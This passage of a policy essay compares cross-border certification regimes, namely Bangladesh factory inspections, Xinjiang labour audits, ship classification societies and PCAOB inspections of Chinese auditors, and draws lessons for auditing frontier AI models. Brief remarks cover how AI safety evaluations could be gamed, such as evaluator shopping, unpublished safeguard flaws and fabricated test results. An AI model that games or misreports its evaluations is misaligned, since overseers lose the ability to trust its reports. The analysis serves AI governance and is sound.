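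confidence after a pass = (0.50 × 0.95 × 1) / (0.50 × 0.95 × 1 + 0.50 × 0.55 × 2) ≈ 46%

The reader began at 50%, so the certificate has slightly lowered their confidence in the model. A harder test would help, and so would requiring every frontier model to take it, though a legal requirement would also encourage audit shopping.

### The Bangladesh Accord

In April 2013 Rana Plaza, a building that housed several garment factories near Dhaka, collapsed and killed more than 1,100 people. The German certifier TÜV Rheinland had audited one of the factories, and ECCHR later filed a complaint about that audit. The Karachi fire had happened only seven months before the collapse, so unions had a strong case that social audits were failing, and they persuaded many brands to sign a different kind of agreement.

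The Accord on Fire and Building Safety in Bangladesh began in May 2013 with 43 companies from 13 countries and two global and eight Bangladeshi union federations, according to WSR Network's *WSR Success Story Bangladesh Accord* (2017). Qualified engineers would inspect the factories, and the public would see the results. The agreement was legally binding on the companies, and the unions could take them to arbitration. One brand settled such a case in 2018 for $2.3 million, most of it for factory repairs.

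| | SA8000 at Ali Enterprises | Bangladesh Accord |
|---|---|---|
| Who paid for the inspection | The factory, with a state subsidy that was larger after a pass | The brands, in proportion to their business |
| Who directed the inspectors | RINA and its local partner | A body in which unions and brands had equal votes |
| Who saw the findings | The factory and its certifiers; RINA withheld the report after the fire | Everyone |
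| What happened after a bad finding | No certificate, though the factory could try again | A deadline for repairs, and loss of the brands' orders if the owner refused |
| How workers could report danger | Interviews during visits, often after coaching | A complaints system and their unions |

The inspectors soon found serious faults. By June 2014 they had published reports with photographs and repair deadlines, and owners had temporarily emptied a dozen unsound factories (Brown, 2014, *Bangladesh blowback*). But after two years, factories had fixed only about 20% of 54,432 problems, and inspectors had verified little more than 2,500 of the repairs, according to the Ethical Trading Initiative.

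The ten-year figures are much better. The International Accord, the programme's successor, reports nearly 56,000 inspections at more than 2,400 factories. It says 140,000 of 170,000 problems, or 82%, were corrected. Workers had filed over 6,000 complaints. These are the programme's own numbers, and there was no randomly chosen comparison group of factories without the programme. But the reports name each factory and fault, so a sceptic can check them, which nobody could do with the Karachi audit.

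The main objections to the Accord concern how much it left out. It covered only factories that supplied its signatories, and only some of the problems in those factories. Devex's *5 years after Rana Plaza, worker safety has improved* found workers safer but still poorly paid and afraid to speak up. NYU's *Five Years After Rana Plaza* credited the foreign programmes with improving many factories but warned that they could not solve every problem. Many factory owners also resented paying for repairs that foreign brands demanded while pressing them for lower prices.

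Publication would be the hardest feature to copy for AI. Publishing a photograph of a locked factory door helps the workers and is of little use to anyone else, but publishing how to defeat a model's safeguards would help criminals until the developer fixed the fault. An AI scheme could publish the number and severity of unfixed faults and give the details only to inspectors from both blocs.

Binding contracts, independent engineers and union votes had made the brands keep their commitments, but the Accord's inspectors also needed the Bangladeshi state's permission to work there. After a factory owner sued, the High Court ordered the Accord to close its Dhaka office in 2018. In 2019 the Accord gained more time by agreeing with the manufacturers' association to hand over its work to a local body. That body, the RMG Sustainability Council, took charge of inspections in June 2020, with factory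 owners on its board alongside the brands and unions.

### Xinjiang

In Xinjiang, in north-western China, that permission existed only in name. Researchers and Western governments accused the authorities of forcing Uyghurs and other Muslims to work, which Beijing denied. Brands that bought cotton or yarn from the region sent auditors to find out whether the accusations were true.

At first, some auditors certified what they saw. One audit of the Huafu textile mill "did not identify any instances of forced labour". *A Letter regarding Xinjiang from Adrian Zenz and Scott Nova* (2020) notes, however, that the mill's own training manager had told Chinese media that the government was sending it workers. A local propaganda bureau had also reported that the prefecture trained Uyghurs before sending them to the mill. The officials evidently saw no reason to hide the programme, and their publicity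 was more informative than the audit.

By September 2020, five organisations had said they would no longer provide labour audits in Xinjiang: Bureau Veritas, TÜV SÜD, Sumerra, RINA and the American certifier WRAP. Three of them had conducted or commissioned audits there, according to a Wall Street Journal report reproduced in the Business & Human Rights Resource Centre's *China*. According to The Trusted Professional, an accountants' publication, the auditors said there were so many police that independent inspection was next to impossible. The Better Cotton Initiative, which certifies cotton growers, left the region in October and called it "an increasingly untenable operating environment", according to Human Rights Watch (2020).

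If an auditor asks a Uyghur spinner whether she works there freely, she will say yes even if her labor is forced, because an official might learn of her answer and her family could suffer for it. Forced and free workers therefore pass the test at the same rate, and by the earlier formula the audit leaves a reader's confidence unchanged. Gujarat's remedies would not help, because a randomly chosen auditor with a generous fixed fee would hear the same answer, and so would the backchecker.

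In 2023, under these conditions, Volkswagen commissioned an audit of a plant in Urumqi that it ran with its Chinese partner SAIC. The German consultancy Löning, working with lawyers from a Shenzhen firm, reported in December that it had found no sign of forced labour among the plant's roughly 200 employees. Markus Löning, the consultancy's founder, admitted that workers could not safely speak openly in interviews and said that the finding rested mainly on documents. Most of his own staff publicly distanced themselves from the project. In September 2024 Zenz analysed a leaked copy of the audit and argued that the auditors had departed from SA8000, the standard they claimed to apply, and that interviews had been streamed live to the law firm's head office. Volkswagen denied misleading anyone and sold the plant that November.

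The audit may have been right about the plant, which was small and no longer assembled cars. The plant's contracts and pay records could have revealed some abuses. But critics of the audit suspected coercion that left no trace in the files, and the audit could not have detected that.

A certifier can vouch only for what the host state lets it observe. The state decides who enters, which papers leave the country and what happens to witnesses afterwards. For years, China kept American regulators from seeing the working papers of Chinese companies' auditors. The United States concluded that this limit on certifiers applied in Xinjiang. Under a law that took effect in June 2022, American customs officials presume that goods from the region involve forced labour unless the importer proves otherwise.

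An auditor can at least refuse to certify, and buyers learned more from the five organisations' withdrawal from Xinjiang than they would have from another clean report. Human Rights Watch's *Social Audit Reforms and Labor Rights Ruse* (2020) urges auditors to be equally frank elsewhere about abuses they cannot detect. Such frankness can lose auditors business, and China is one of the largest markets for several of these firms. The Wire China's *Crisis of Confidence* (2022) reports that China forced the American labour auditor Verité to close its office there in 2021. An AI certifier with many Chinese clients would have to weigh the same risk before withdrawing, and one that depended on American government contracts would face a similar choice in the United States.

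Rivals can test an open-weight model without the host state's permission, but the engineers who know what a developer left out of its safety report are harder to reach. An outside auditor would need their government's permission to interview them, and could trust their answers only if they were able to speak without fear.

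## Ship classification: one certifiers' club with members from rival states

Auditors in Xinjiang could see only what the Chinese state let them see. Suspicious foreigners can examine a merchant ship more easily, because it calls at their ports. Private certifiers have graded ships since the eighteenth century, and for more than fifty years American, west European and Soviet (later Russian) certifiers belonged to the same association. A Chinese certifier joined in 1988 and is still a member. The Russian certifier lost its membership in 2022.

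### What a classification society does

A classification society writes technical rules for hulls and machinery and checks ships against them. Its engineers approve the plans, and its surveyors inspect the ship during construction and every year while it is in service. About every five years they carry out a special survey, usually in dry dock, and measure how much steel the ship has lost to rust. A surveyor who finds a badly corroded plate can impose a condition of class, which is an order to repair it by a certain date. An owner who misses the date can lose the ship's class certificate.

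Insurers cannot inspect every ship they cover, so they ask for a classification society's certificate. Ports ask for it too, according to MarineLink's *Russia Dropped from Ship Certification Body as Sanctions Bite* (2022). Flag states, the countries where owners register their ships, depend on the societies even more. Treaties make flag states responsible for their ships' safety, but some of the largest registers belong to small countries with few surveyors. These countries authorise societies to issue the official safety certificates for them. More than 50 societies exist worldwide, according to *Classification societies*, from the EU's maritime safety agency, EMSA. EU members may authorise only the 11 that the EU recognises.

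The shipowner chooses the classification society, pays it and can leave it. A demanding surveyor can keep a tanker in dry dock for an extra month, which gives the owner a reason to switch societies, much as a bank with a doubtful bond has a reason to try another rating agency. Societies compete for these owners; the Croatian Register of Shipping, for example, advertises its "very reasonable pricing policy" to those thinking of switching. The flag state is an imperfect check on this competition because it earns fees from the same ships.

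Cariou and Wolff (2011), in *Do Port State Control Inspections Influence Flag- and Class-hopping Phenomena in Shipping?*, used six years of port inspections of 7,500 vessels to study which ships change flag and classification society. Ships in relatively bad condition were more likely to change, as were ships that had changed before. Some of their owners may have been avoiding repairs, while others may have wanted to look less suspicious to port inspectors, who consider a ship's flag and society when deciding which ships to board.

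### How the Soviet and Chinese societies joined

Seven societies founded the International Association of Classification Societies (IACS) in Hamburg on 11 September 1968, three weeks after Soviet tanks entered Prague. Five were west European, one was American and one Japanese. The USSR Register of Shipping joined on 1 November 1969, according to IACS's chronology (2022). Poland's register joined eleven months later, and the China Classification Society on 31 May 1988.

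The Soviet Union had practical reasons to join. Its merchant fleet earned foreign currency in Western ports, where harbour authorities and insurers wanted a certificate they recognised. China joined when its relations with Washington were unusually good, so its admission is weaker evidence that rivals can belong to the same club.

The chair rotated among the members. A Soviet official took it in January 1973, and the council met in Leningrad that May. In June 1982, while Poland was under martial law and American sanctions, the council met in Gdansk. Two weeks later the Polish chairman handed the chair to an American.

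### Rules against shopping and capture

If one society accepts thinner steel than another, it will attract owners who want a cheaper ship. IACS members therefore adopted common structural rules for bulk carriers and oil tankers, which they have applied since April 2006. An owner ordering a tanker can no longer save steel by switching from one member to another. The rules do less to standardise how surveyors judge corroded steel when they inspect a ship.

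Audits of the classification societies are meant to catch members whose surveyors have become too friendly with shipowners. IACS agreed on an audit scheme in 1991 and at first used its own auditors. In January 2008, European Commission officials raided the head offices of five members in a competition case. IACS settled in October 2009 without any finding against it and, as part of the settlement, handed the audits to independent accredited bodies.

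These bodies now audit every member each year, according to IACS's *FAQs*. An observer for the International Maritime Organization (IMO), the UN's shipping agency, attends several audits a year and reports on the scheme to the IMO's safety committee. But under IACS's *Quality Commitment*, each society selects its own auditor from an approved list, so the certifiers are themselves clients of the auditors they choose. The audits also use an extended version of ISO 9001, a general quality management standard that, like ISO/IEC 42001, deals mainly with procedures.

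The rule on changing society deals with shopping most directly. Suppose the owner of an 18-year-old tanker misses a March deadline to replace a corroded bulkhead and applies to another member in April. Under IACS's *Procedure for Transfer of Class* (2021), the new society must notify the old one within two working days, and the old one then has two more to send a list of all overdue surveys and repairs. Because the ship is over fifteen years old, only the old society can clear the overdue items, and the new one may not issue even an interim certificate until it does. With a younger ship, the new society could check the repair itself.

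Repairs that are not yet due keep their original deadlines. The old society must also make its survey records, including steel thickness measurements, available within a month. The new society does its own entry survey, which for tankers and bulk carriers of this age is a full special or intermediate survey, according to Lloyd's Register's *Transfer of class*.

The owner therefore has to replace the bulkhead either way, which removes the most obvious gain from switching societies. But an owner can still choose a society that is likely to find fewer faults next time. If the old society doesn't reply within three working days, the new one may rely on papers from the owner. The rule also binds only societies in the audit scheme, so an owner can avoid it by switching to one outside the scheme.

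A similar rule for AI would require a developer's new evaluator to get the previous evaluator's unresolved findings before certifying anything, and would leave retesting serious faults to the previous evaluator. Developers would first have to loosen their confidentiality terms.

### The Erika and the Prestige

The Erika, a Maltese-flagged tanker built in 1975, broke in two off Brittany on 12 December 1999 and spilled about 20,000 tonnes of heavy fuel oil. In 1998 its owner had moved it from the French society Bureau Veritas to RINA, the Italian society that later certified the Karachi factory, and RINA carried out the ship's five-year survey that year. In November 1999 a RINA surveyor noticed corrosion, asked for it to be examined more closely in January, and let the ship sail. French investigators concluded that corrosion had weakened the hull until it failed.

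A rule about overdue repairs could not have saved the Erika, because the outcome depended on how RINA, the ship's new classification society, judged the rust. A Paris court convicted RINA in 2008, together with the oil company Total, the ship's owner and its manager. RINA argued that it shared the immunity of Malta, for which it had issued certificates, but France's highest court upheld the convictions in 2012. RINA faced much greater legal risk here than after the Karachi fire because the oil came ashore in France, which allowed French judges to try an Italian certifier over a Maltese ship.

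The owner of the tanker Prestige had not switched classification societies. The American Bureau of Shipping (ABS) had classed the ship since it was built and had approved major repairs in China in 2001. The hull opened in a storm off north-western Spain on 13 November 2002. Spain ordered the ship out to sea, where it broke up six days later. It spilled more than 60,000 tonnes of oil in all. An inquiry by the Bahamas, the flag state, could not establish for certain why the hull had failed. Spain sued ABS in New York and lost in 2012, when an appeals court found too little evidence that ABS had been reckless.

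Neither society lost its place in the association, and both went on to chair it, RINA from July 2003 and ABS from July 2005. But the association withdrew the Polish register's associate status in June 2000, within three months of the sinking of the Leader L, which killed 18 people. The Polish register may have done worse work, but it is also easier to expel a small member than a founder.

European governments responded by doing more of the checking themselves. After the Erika, the EU gave the European Commission power to suspend a society's recognition, tightened port inspections, sped up the phase-out of single-hull tankers and created EMSA. After the Prestige, it banned single-hull tankers from entering its ports with heavy fuel oil. The Commission now assesses each recognised society every two years, using EMSA's inspectors. EU law also requires a separate body to assess the societies'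 quality systems. IACS's commitments in *Case COMP/39416 Ship Classification* distinguish this assessment from the association's own scheme.

### Whether port records separate strict societies from lax ones

Countries also inspect foreign ships in their own ports and detain those that are unsafe. If the inspector decides that the society should have caught the fault, the detention counts against the society. The Paris MoU, an agreement among European port authorities and Canada, publishes the totals. The table shows some results from the Paris MoU's *Recognized Organization Performance Table 2023-2025* (2026), with rates calculated from its counts.

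| Society | Inspections | Detentions counted against it | Rate | Rating |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| American Bureau of Shipping | 6,270 | 5 | 0.08% | High |
| Lloyd's Register | 11,729 | 25 | 0.21% | High |
| China Classification Society | 1,360 | 4 | 0.29% | High |
| RINA | 6,878 | 25 | 0.36% | High |
| Russian Maritime Register of Shipping | 146 | 0 | 0% | High |
| Bulgarian Register of Shipping | 273 | 11 | 4.0% | Low |
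| Societies with fewer than 60 inspections, pooled | 342 | 35 | 10.2% | Low |

Detention rates do differ between broad groups of societies. The twelve current members of IACS had 172 such detentions in 69,352 inspections, or 0.25%. All the others except the Russian register had 130 in 4,686, or 2.8%, about eleven times the IACS rate. Small societies probably attract older ships, which accounts for some of the gap. The Chinese society's rate is close to those of the European societies, even though most of the inspectors worked for European governments.

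The ratings are much less useful for comparing the large societies, because the standard is generous. The Paris MoU treats 2% as normal and adds a margin for chance. For N inspections, its limits are

0.02N ± (0.5 + 1.645 × √(N × 0.02 × 0.98))

For ABS this gives limits of 107 and 144 detentions. A society below the lower limit rates high and one above the upper limit rates low, so ABS could have had twenty times as many detentions and kept its top rating. When there are few inspections, a clean record can be luck. A society with a true detention rate of 2% would still have about a 5% chance of no detentions in 146 inspections. The Russian register's earlier result is better evidence of its quality, since Paris MoU (2025) counted only one detention in 476 inspections for 2022 to 2024.

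From July 2027, the Paris MoU will compare each classification society with the overall average and list the small ones by name, according to its *Information on new RO performance calculation*. It will also count a detention against whichever society issued the relevant certificate. Inspectors will no longer have to judge who was to blame, but they will still have to decide whether a fault is serious enough to detain the ship. Kühl (2026), in *Ensuring consistency in PSCO qualification schemes*, reports that marine insurers worry about inspectors' uneven training, which can lead two ports to treat the same fault differently.

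A detention is also only a rough sign of danger, so a society with an excellent port record can still certify a ship that sinks, as the Erika did. TradeWinds describes research in which more than 70% of the ships in serious incidents in 2020 or 2021 had not had a port inspection that year. That figure may be unusually high because the pandemic was disrupting inspections.

### How the Russian register lost its membership

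Russia began its full-scale invasion of Ukraine on 24 February 2022. On 11 March the IACS council withdrew the Russian Maritime Register of Shipping's membership. The association's statement, in Maritime London's *IACS Council withdraws Russian Register’s membership of IACS* (2022), cites legal advice and sanctions imposed by Britain, where the association is based. The EU had also sanctioned the register as a state-owned company, according to Lloyd's List. Under the association's charter, withdrawing a membership required the agreement of at least three-quarters of the members, or nine out of twelve.

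According to the Russian Maritime Register of Shipping's *International Association of Classification Societies has taken an illegitimate decision to withdraw* (2022), three-quarters voted for the withdrawal by secret ballot, over some members' objections, and the council acknowledged that the register was still competent. The register had an interest in reporting this, but the port records support the claim of competence, and the association's stated reason was legal, not technical. Three days after the vote, ABS (2022) announced that it was withdrawing its services from all Russian vessels.

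### Where the sanctioned tankers went

Russia and other sanctioned countries export much of their oil through the shadow fleet, tankers with obscure owners and often false papers. Some of these ships at first held certificates from the Indian Register of Shipping, a member of IACS. The Register has cancelled certification for 235 ships, mostly oil tankers, since 2023, its chairman told Reuters (MarineLink, *India's Ship Certifier Cancels Certification for More Than 200 Vessels Amidst Sanctions*, 2026). It now refuses any ship under American, European or British sanctions.

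Many sanctioned tankers have since moved to a well-known society, the Russian register. The tracking firm Windward examined 38 shadow tankers under the flag of Equatorial Guinea and found that the Russian register classed 26, all of which had joined between February 2025 and June 2026. The other 12 had lost their class, and Windward could not tell who certified them now, if anyone. Other tankers have taken the Russian flag. KSE Institute (2026), a research centre in Kyiv, found that 81 of the 82 tankers exporting oil under that flag in early 2026 belonged to the shadow fleet.

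Port inspectors have also found more ships with fraudulent registrations and certificates, according to Maritime Professional's *Paris MoU Tackles Fraudulent Certificates* (2026). But they can check only the ships that come to their ports, and EU sanctions bar listed tankers from EU ports. Inspectors there seldom see the ships that most need inspection, so the Russian register's clean record is weak evidence about those ships.

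Returning these ships to ordinary trade will be hard. In October 2026 the American energy secretary, Chris Wright, announced a plan to convert "dark tankers" into legitimate ones. Morizur, in *Can a US-Approved Sale Clean a Shadow Fleet Tanker?*, argues that insurers will decide whether it works. Ten of the twelve main insurance clubs operate from Britain, the EU or Norway, which don't have to lift their sanctions when the United States does. The tanker owners' association INTERTANKO wants returning ships to pass new inspections and obtain recognised class, according to The Maritime Executive's *Tanker Industry Highlights Conditions to “Rehabilitate” Shadow Fleet*. A society that accepts such a ship may lack several years of its survey records, because the transfer rule does not oblige outsiders to keep or share them.

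### Why the club survived the Cold War but not 2022

On a hopeful reading, the association lasted because everybody had ships and ports at stake. A Soviet tanker with a corroded hull could pollute a French beach, and a Western one could sink in a Soviet harbour. The association survived the Soviet invasion of Afghanistan and martial law in Poland, so it could withstand a good deal of hostility.

The more pessimistic reading is that the shared membership lasted only until the rivalry affected the club. Expulsion took fifteen days, despite half a century of membership and a good safety record. This reading fits 2022 better, but it doesn't explain why the rivalry had not affected the club before. Part of the answer may be the association's location. For most of the Cold War, it had no permanent secretariat. It agreed in principle to set one up in June 1991, under a Soviet chairman, and opened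 it in London the next year. In 2022, British sanctions law applied to the whole association.

The other members could also manage without the Russian register. The Lieber Institute's *War Sanctions Steadily Degrade the Russian Maritime Sector* notes that the remaining eleven covered more than 90% of the world's merchant tonnage. The Chinese society would be much harder to lose, because China builds more than half of the world's new ships. China's shipbuilding probably protects the society's membership better than its record in port does, but this is untested because no Western government has yet sanctioned the society.

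Port inspection has survived the break better than membership because it needs no agreement between the classification societies. A country can board and inspect any ship in its harbour, whoever certified it. The nearest equivalent in AI is testing the models that a rival's developers release abroad, but a country can't do this with a closed model that its developer keeps at home.

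## Company audits in China: how American inspectors gained access

Port inspectors can board a rival's ship because it comes to their port, but the evidence behind a company's accounts stays in its auditor's office. For more than a decade, the Chinese government denied American inspectors access to that evidence. It relented in 2022, and the inspectors have returned every year since.

### The board that inspects auditors

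A company whose shares trade in the United States must publish accounts that an outside auditor has examined. The company hires and pays the auditor, as polluting plants did in Gujarat. After the energy trader Enron and the telephone company WorldCom collapsed in accounting scandals, Congress created the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board (PCAOB) in 2002 to check the auditors. The PCAOB works under the SEC.

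The board picks some of an audit firm's past audits and reads the work papers, the file in which the auditor records its evidence. Suppose a company reports $200 million in the bank. The file should contain a confirmation that the auditor got directly from the bank. If it contains only a statement that the company supplied, the inspectors record a deficiency, even if the company's accounts are accurate.

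The law also applies to foreign auditors of American-listed companies. Exempting them would have left "a significant loophole", according to a passage from the law's history that George Botic, then the PCAOB's acting chairman, quoted in his 2025 speech *Financial Statement Auditors*. The board inspects auditors in more than 50 jurisdictions.

### Why the files stayed closed

In 2009 the China Securities Regulatory Commission (CSRC) issued rules requiring foreign regulators to get Chinese approval before inspecting anything on the mainland. Either Chinese officials had to lead the inspection or the foreign regulators had to rely on Chinese results, according to Winston & Strawn's *Updates on Audit Oversight Cooperation Between U.S. PCAOB and Chinese Authorities* (2022). A later securities law barred anyone from sending related documents abroad without permission.

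These rules left the auditors unable to obey both American and Chinese law. When the SEC demanded audit papers from the Chinese affiliates of the four largest accounting networks, the affiliates replied that handing them over would break Chinese law. Each affiliate paid $500,000 in 2015 to settle the SEC's case.

In 2016 the two governments tried a pilot inspection of one mainland firm, and they describe it differently. According to the South China Morning Post's *China's securities regulator signals willingness to work with US over audit inspections*, the CSRC said it had helped the Americans review the firm's quality controls and the work papers of three companies. In 2020 it insisted that China had never prohibited firms from providing papers to foreign regulators (CGTN's *China securities authority*, 2020). The Americans said they could not finish the pilot because Chinese officials had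 withheld some papers and blacked out parts of others. Both accounts may well be true, since the officials could have supplied many papers but removed the important ones.

The concern about secrecy had some basis. The law firm Winston & Strawn doubted that anyone could rule out a large state company's audit files indirectly revealing national plans. But the Chinese government also owned some of the companies whose files it could judge secret.

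### What the refusals revealed about inspection

Because some governments barred the board and others did not, economists could compare auditors who expected an inspection with those who did not. Lamoreaux (2016) made this comparison for foreign companies listed in the United States in *Does PCAOB inspection access improve audit quality?* Auditors open to inspection gave more warnings that a client might not survive the coming year and reported more serious weaknesses in clients' financial controls. Their clients also showed fewer signs of manipulating their profits. The benefit appeared even in countries with their own audit regulator.

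Clients dislike such warnings, so an auditor who gives more of them is probably less captured by its clients. But nervous auditors could also give too many warnings, and Lamoreaux had no equivalent of Gujarat's backchecks to show which ones were right. Countries that refuse inspectors may also differ from the rest in ways that affect their audits.

Later work supports the same conclusion. Fung, Raman and Zhu (2017), in *Does the PCAOB international inspection program improve audit quality*, studied companies in 55 countries that had no American listing but shared an auditor with companies that did. The audits of the companies they studied improved after the board first inspected the auditor, beyond any improvement from the threat of inspection alone. Auditors apparently extend the improvements they make for American inspectors to their other clients.

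Other economists asked whether inspections made investors trust company accounts more. If so, an unexpected profit figure should move a company's share price more. Gipper, Leuz and Maffett (2015), in *Public Audit Oversight and Reporting Credibility*, found that prices responded more strongly after the inspection regime began. Companies came under the regime at different times, so a general change in the market is an unlikely explanation. Shroff found that foreign clients of inspected auditors could raise outside money more easily. These effects matter more for certification between rivals than a rise in audit quality alone, because a certificate is useful only if it changes its reader's mind. However, all these studies predate the Chinese inspections, and American investors may not extend the same trust to a Chinese firm.

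### A law with a date in it

In April 2020 Luckin Coffee, a Chinese chain listed in New York, disclosed that staff had apparently invented about $300 million of sales. The Senate passed the Holding Foreign Companies Accountable Act the next month, and it became law in December. The act required the SEC to ban trading in a company's shares if the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board found, three years in a row, that a foreign government had kept it from inspecting the company's auditor.

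The board made its first such finding in December 2021. One of its objections was that Chinese officials insisted on reviewing audit papers before its inspectors saw them, according to Thomson Reuters' *PCAOB issues report on China Hong Kong determinations* (2021). Two more findings would have started the trading bans in 2024. About 200 Chinese companies, worth some $1.3 trillion, were listed on American exchanges, according to the Congressional Research Service's *U.S.-China Auditing Agreement and Issues for Congress* (2022).

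On 26 August 2022 the board signed an agreement with the CSRC and China's finance ministry. The text is still secret, reportedly at China's request, but each side published its own description. The table compares these descriptions with the board's account of its first inspections that autumn (PCAOB, 2022).

| | American description | Chinese description | Autumn 2022 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Choice of audits | The board alone chooses, without consulting China | The two sides communicate thoroughly in planning inspections | The board chose two firms and five audits, then added three more audits |
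| Files | Complete, with nothing blacked out | Chinese officials obtain the papers and pass them on | Inspectors read thousands of pages and reported no gaps |
| Interviews | Direct access to everyone who worked on the audit | Chinese officials take part and assist | Chinese officials arranged every interview the board wanted |
| Sensitive data | Inspectors may have to read some of it on the spot, but can keep what they need | Special procedures protect personal and other sensitive data | The board received two large batches of copies, both on time |

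More than 30 staff from the U.S. Public Company Accounting Oversight Board spent nine weeks in Hong Kong. *China sends regulators to Hong Kong to assist U.S. audit inspection* (Xie, Zhu and Li, 2022) reported that Beijing sent about ten officials to assist them. The board selected the kinds of audits that China had previously kept closed, including those of large state-owned companies. In December it withdrew its finding that China was obstructing inspections.

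China's secrecy concerns restricted how the American inspectors worked, but they still chose what to examine. They received audit papers through the CSRC, which therefore always knew what they had seen. They worked in Hong Kong and could read personal data but not automatically take it away. Davis Polk's *U.S. and Chinese regulators made progress on PCAOB oversight* (2022) adds that China had already proposed dropping its requirement that Chinese officials conduct most of any inspection. The CSRC also said that audit papers generally contain no state secrets, which let it open the files without appearing to give any away.

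The most worrying of these terms is the one that lets officials sit in on interviews. An accountant who knows that a client faked its sales may hesitate to say so in front of someone from the finance ministry. This problem is milder than the one auditors faced in Xinjiang, and documents partly make up for it, since inspectors can still see that a bank confirmation is missing when officials are present.

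The agreement is also formally reciprocal. Zou (2022), in *China and US Settle Audit Oversight Cooperation Agreement*, reports that each side may inspect the relevant firms in the other's jurisdiction. China has had little use for this right because American companies seldom raise money on mainland exchanges, but the provision allowed Beijing to present the deal as cooperation between equals.

Some of the most sensitive companies avoided inspection by delisting from New York. Two weeks before the signing, five of China's largest state-owned companies, including PetroChina and China Life, announced that they would do so. Their departure may have made the deal easier to reach.

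### What the inspectors found

In May 2023 the PCAOB published the first reports from these inspections. It found serious deficiencies in all four audits it examined at KPMG's mainland firm and in three of the four at PwC's Hong Kong firm. About 40% of all the audits it inspected worldwide that year had such deficiencies. Because the board had looked for risky audits, the seven out of eight can't be used to estimate how often Chinese audits are deficient. The board also said that first inspections elsewhere had produced similar results.

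The poor result made the new access more believable because it suggested that officials had not effectively removed evidence of problems from the files before handing them over.

Eight audits are still very few. Had the board drawn them at random from 200 companies, a government that wanted to protect one particular company would have had a 96% chance of seeing it escape. If one audit in ten had been false, the chance that the eight included at least one would have been

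1 − 0.9⁸ ≈ 57%

A second round in 2023 covered about a dozen companies, including the ride-hailing firm Didi, according to the Taipei Times (2023). The board expected to have inspected firms with 99% of the relevant market by the end of that year, but it still read only some of each firm's files. An overseer of AI audits could examine the file on every major model because there are so few frontier developers.

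The board imposed its first penalties in November 2023. It fined PwC's mainland and Hong Kong firms a total of $7 million because staff had shared answers to internal training tests, and fined Haoxin, a smaller mainland firm, $750,000 in a case involving a false audit report. Caixin's *PCAOB在上海进行审计检查 主席现场观摩* (2026) lists a further penalty in March 2024 against three partners of KPMG's Chinese firm.

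### Evergrande and the false site visits

A much larger failure involved PwC, one of these firms, which audited the property developer Evergrande for more than a decade and approved its accounts. In March 2024 the CSRC announced that Evergrande's main unit in mainland China had overstated its revenue by 564 billion yuan, about $78 billion, in 2019 and 2020. The unit had booked sales of flats before they were ready to hand over.

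That September the Chinese authorities suspended PwC's mainland firm for six months and imposed penalties of 441 million yuan, about $62 million. They found that PwC had at least tolerated the fraud. Its staff were supposed to visit building sites to check whether flats were finished, but 88% of their visit records did not match what had happened.

American inspectors had no right to see this audit. Evergrande's shares traded in Hong Kong, and the false accounts predated the agreement. Hong Kong's audit regulator, the AFRC, has needed an arrangement with mainland authorities to inspect audit papers kept on the mainland. Fung and colleagues' findings suggest that earlier American inspections might have made PwC more careful with clients like Evergrande, but nobody can show that they would have.

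Whether the inspectors would have caught the fraud if they had been allowed to look depends on what the audit files contained. They could easily have spotted a missing record of a site visit, but a neat, false record would have looked complete, and somebody would have had to go to the site to discover that the building had no roof. An overseer that reads only an AI auditor's files would have the same weakness. It might notice that the auditor never tested a model for biological risks, but it could easily accept invented test results unless it reran some of the tests.

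Both governments also turned out to want honest audits from PwC. China's penalty was about twenty times what the American board had imposed on the mainland firm, though for a far graver offence. Beijing had its own investors and homebuyers to protect, so it had reason to want honest accounts whether or not Washington did. But it acted only after Evergrande had collapsed, so the case is weak evidence of how it would treat the auditor of a company it still wanted to protect.

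### New listings and a new board

By September 2025 the PCAOB was in its fourth year of Chinese inspections and had reported serious findings at every firm. In his speech, Botic described a newer concern about the roughly 70 mainland companies that had listed in the United States that year, most of which used auditors from outside China. The PCAOB can inspect those auditors, but a small American firm with a mainland client may leave much of the work to local accountants. In December the PCAOB announced a penalty against an American firm that had failed to supervise an unregistered firm in China.

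In 2025 the House of Representatives voted to abolish the board and move its duties to the SEC, but the Senate dropped the plan. The SEC appointed Demetrios Logothetis as the board's chairman, along with other new members, in January 2026. Bloomberg Tax's *Chinese Auditor Oversight Set for Renewed Scrutiny Under Atkins* (2026) reports that SEC chairman Paul Atkins told senators that Chinese auditors would be "one of the main issues" for the new members.

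Enforcement has been slower since then. *PCAOB issues first enforcement order since January* (Ho, 2026) reports that the new board issued its first order in July, against Zhen Hui, a small Hong Kong firm. Zhen Hui had checked clients' revenue by comparing their sales ledgers with invoices the clients had also produced. It lost its registration and, together with its managing partner, had to pay $60,000. *PCAOB reorganizes investor advocate and other offices* (Cohn, 2026) reports that the board also planned to close the office that represents investors. The board's budget for 2027 is $350 million (Umesh, 2026, *PCAOB approves five-year strategy and $350m budget for 2027*), down from about $400 million in 2025.

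Logothetis also wants inspectors to use audit firms' own assessments to find risky clients, as Bloomberg Law's *US Audit Board Chair Pledges to Modernize Inspections Program* (2026) reports. This could let the board inspect more audits for the same money. In China, though, it would give the firms some influence over which files are inspected, a choice the Americans had spent years trying to take away from the Chinese side.

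The arrangement with China has so far survived these changes. In October 2026 Logothetis spent four days there, watched an inspection in Shanghai and met the head of the CSRC, according to China Economic Review's *US top auditor visits China for inspections* (2026). He was the first head of the board to visit the mainland. Caixin reports that the Americans said they had not lowered their standards for Chinese inspections.

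### Whether AI has a comparable lever

Years of negotiation had produced only a memorandum and a failed pilot. China agreed to full inspection only after the law set a deadline and a heavy penalty for refusing. A ban would also have hurt American shareholders, but the threat was believable because Congress had left the SEC little discretion. China could also avoid the ban, since the companies would keep their listings if the inspectors got in. The threat remains in place because the board can declare China obstructive again at any time, and Congress has since shortened the countdown to a ban from three years to two.

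Developers of frontier models now face no similar threat. Chinese developers can raise money outside the United States, as Zhipu and MiniMax did in Hong Kong in January 2026. Washington could ban their products, but it cannot recall an open-weight model that thousands of people have already downloaded. Beijing has even less leverage over American developers, because they do not offer their leading models in China.

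Access to advanced American chips is a stronger incentive because Chinese developers want them badly. The United States could in principle license more of them to companies that admit inspectors. But it restricts chips to slow China's military and technological progress, and an honest safety audit would not remove that motive. A Chinese developer that expected to lose the chips regardless of what its auditors found would have no reason to open its files.

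The European Union may be better placed to set a condition that both sides would accept, because American and Chinese developers both want European customers. The EU could require each developer to let an outside overseer examine its auditor's files by a fixed date. The developers with the most to hide could still give up the market, as PetroChina did, and a government would probably encourage that if a model had military uses.

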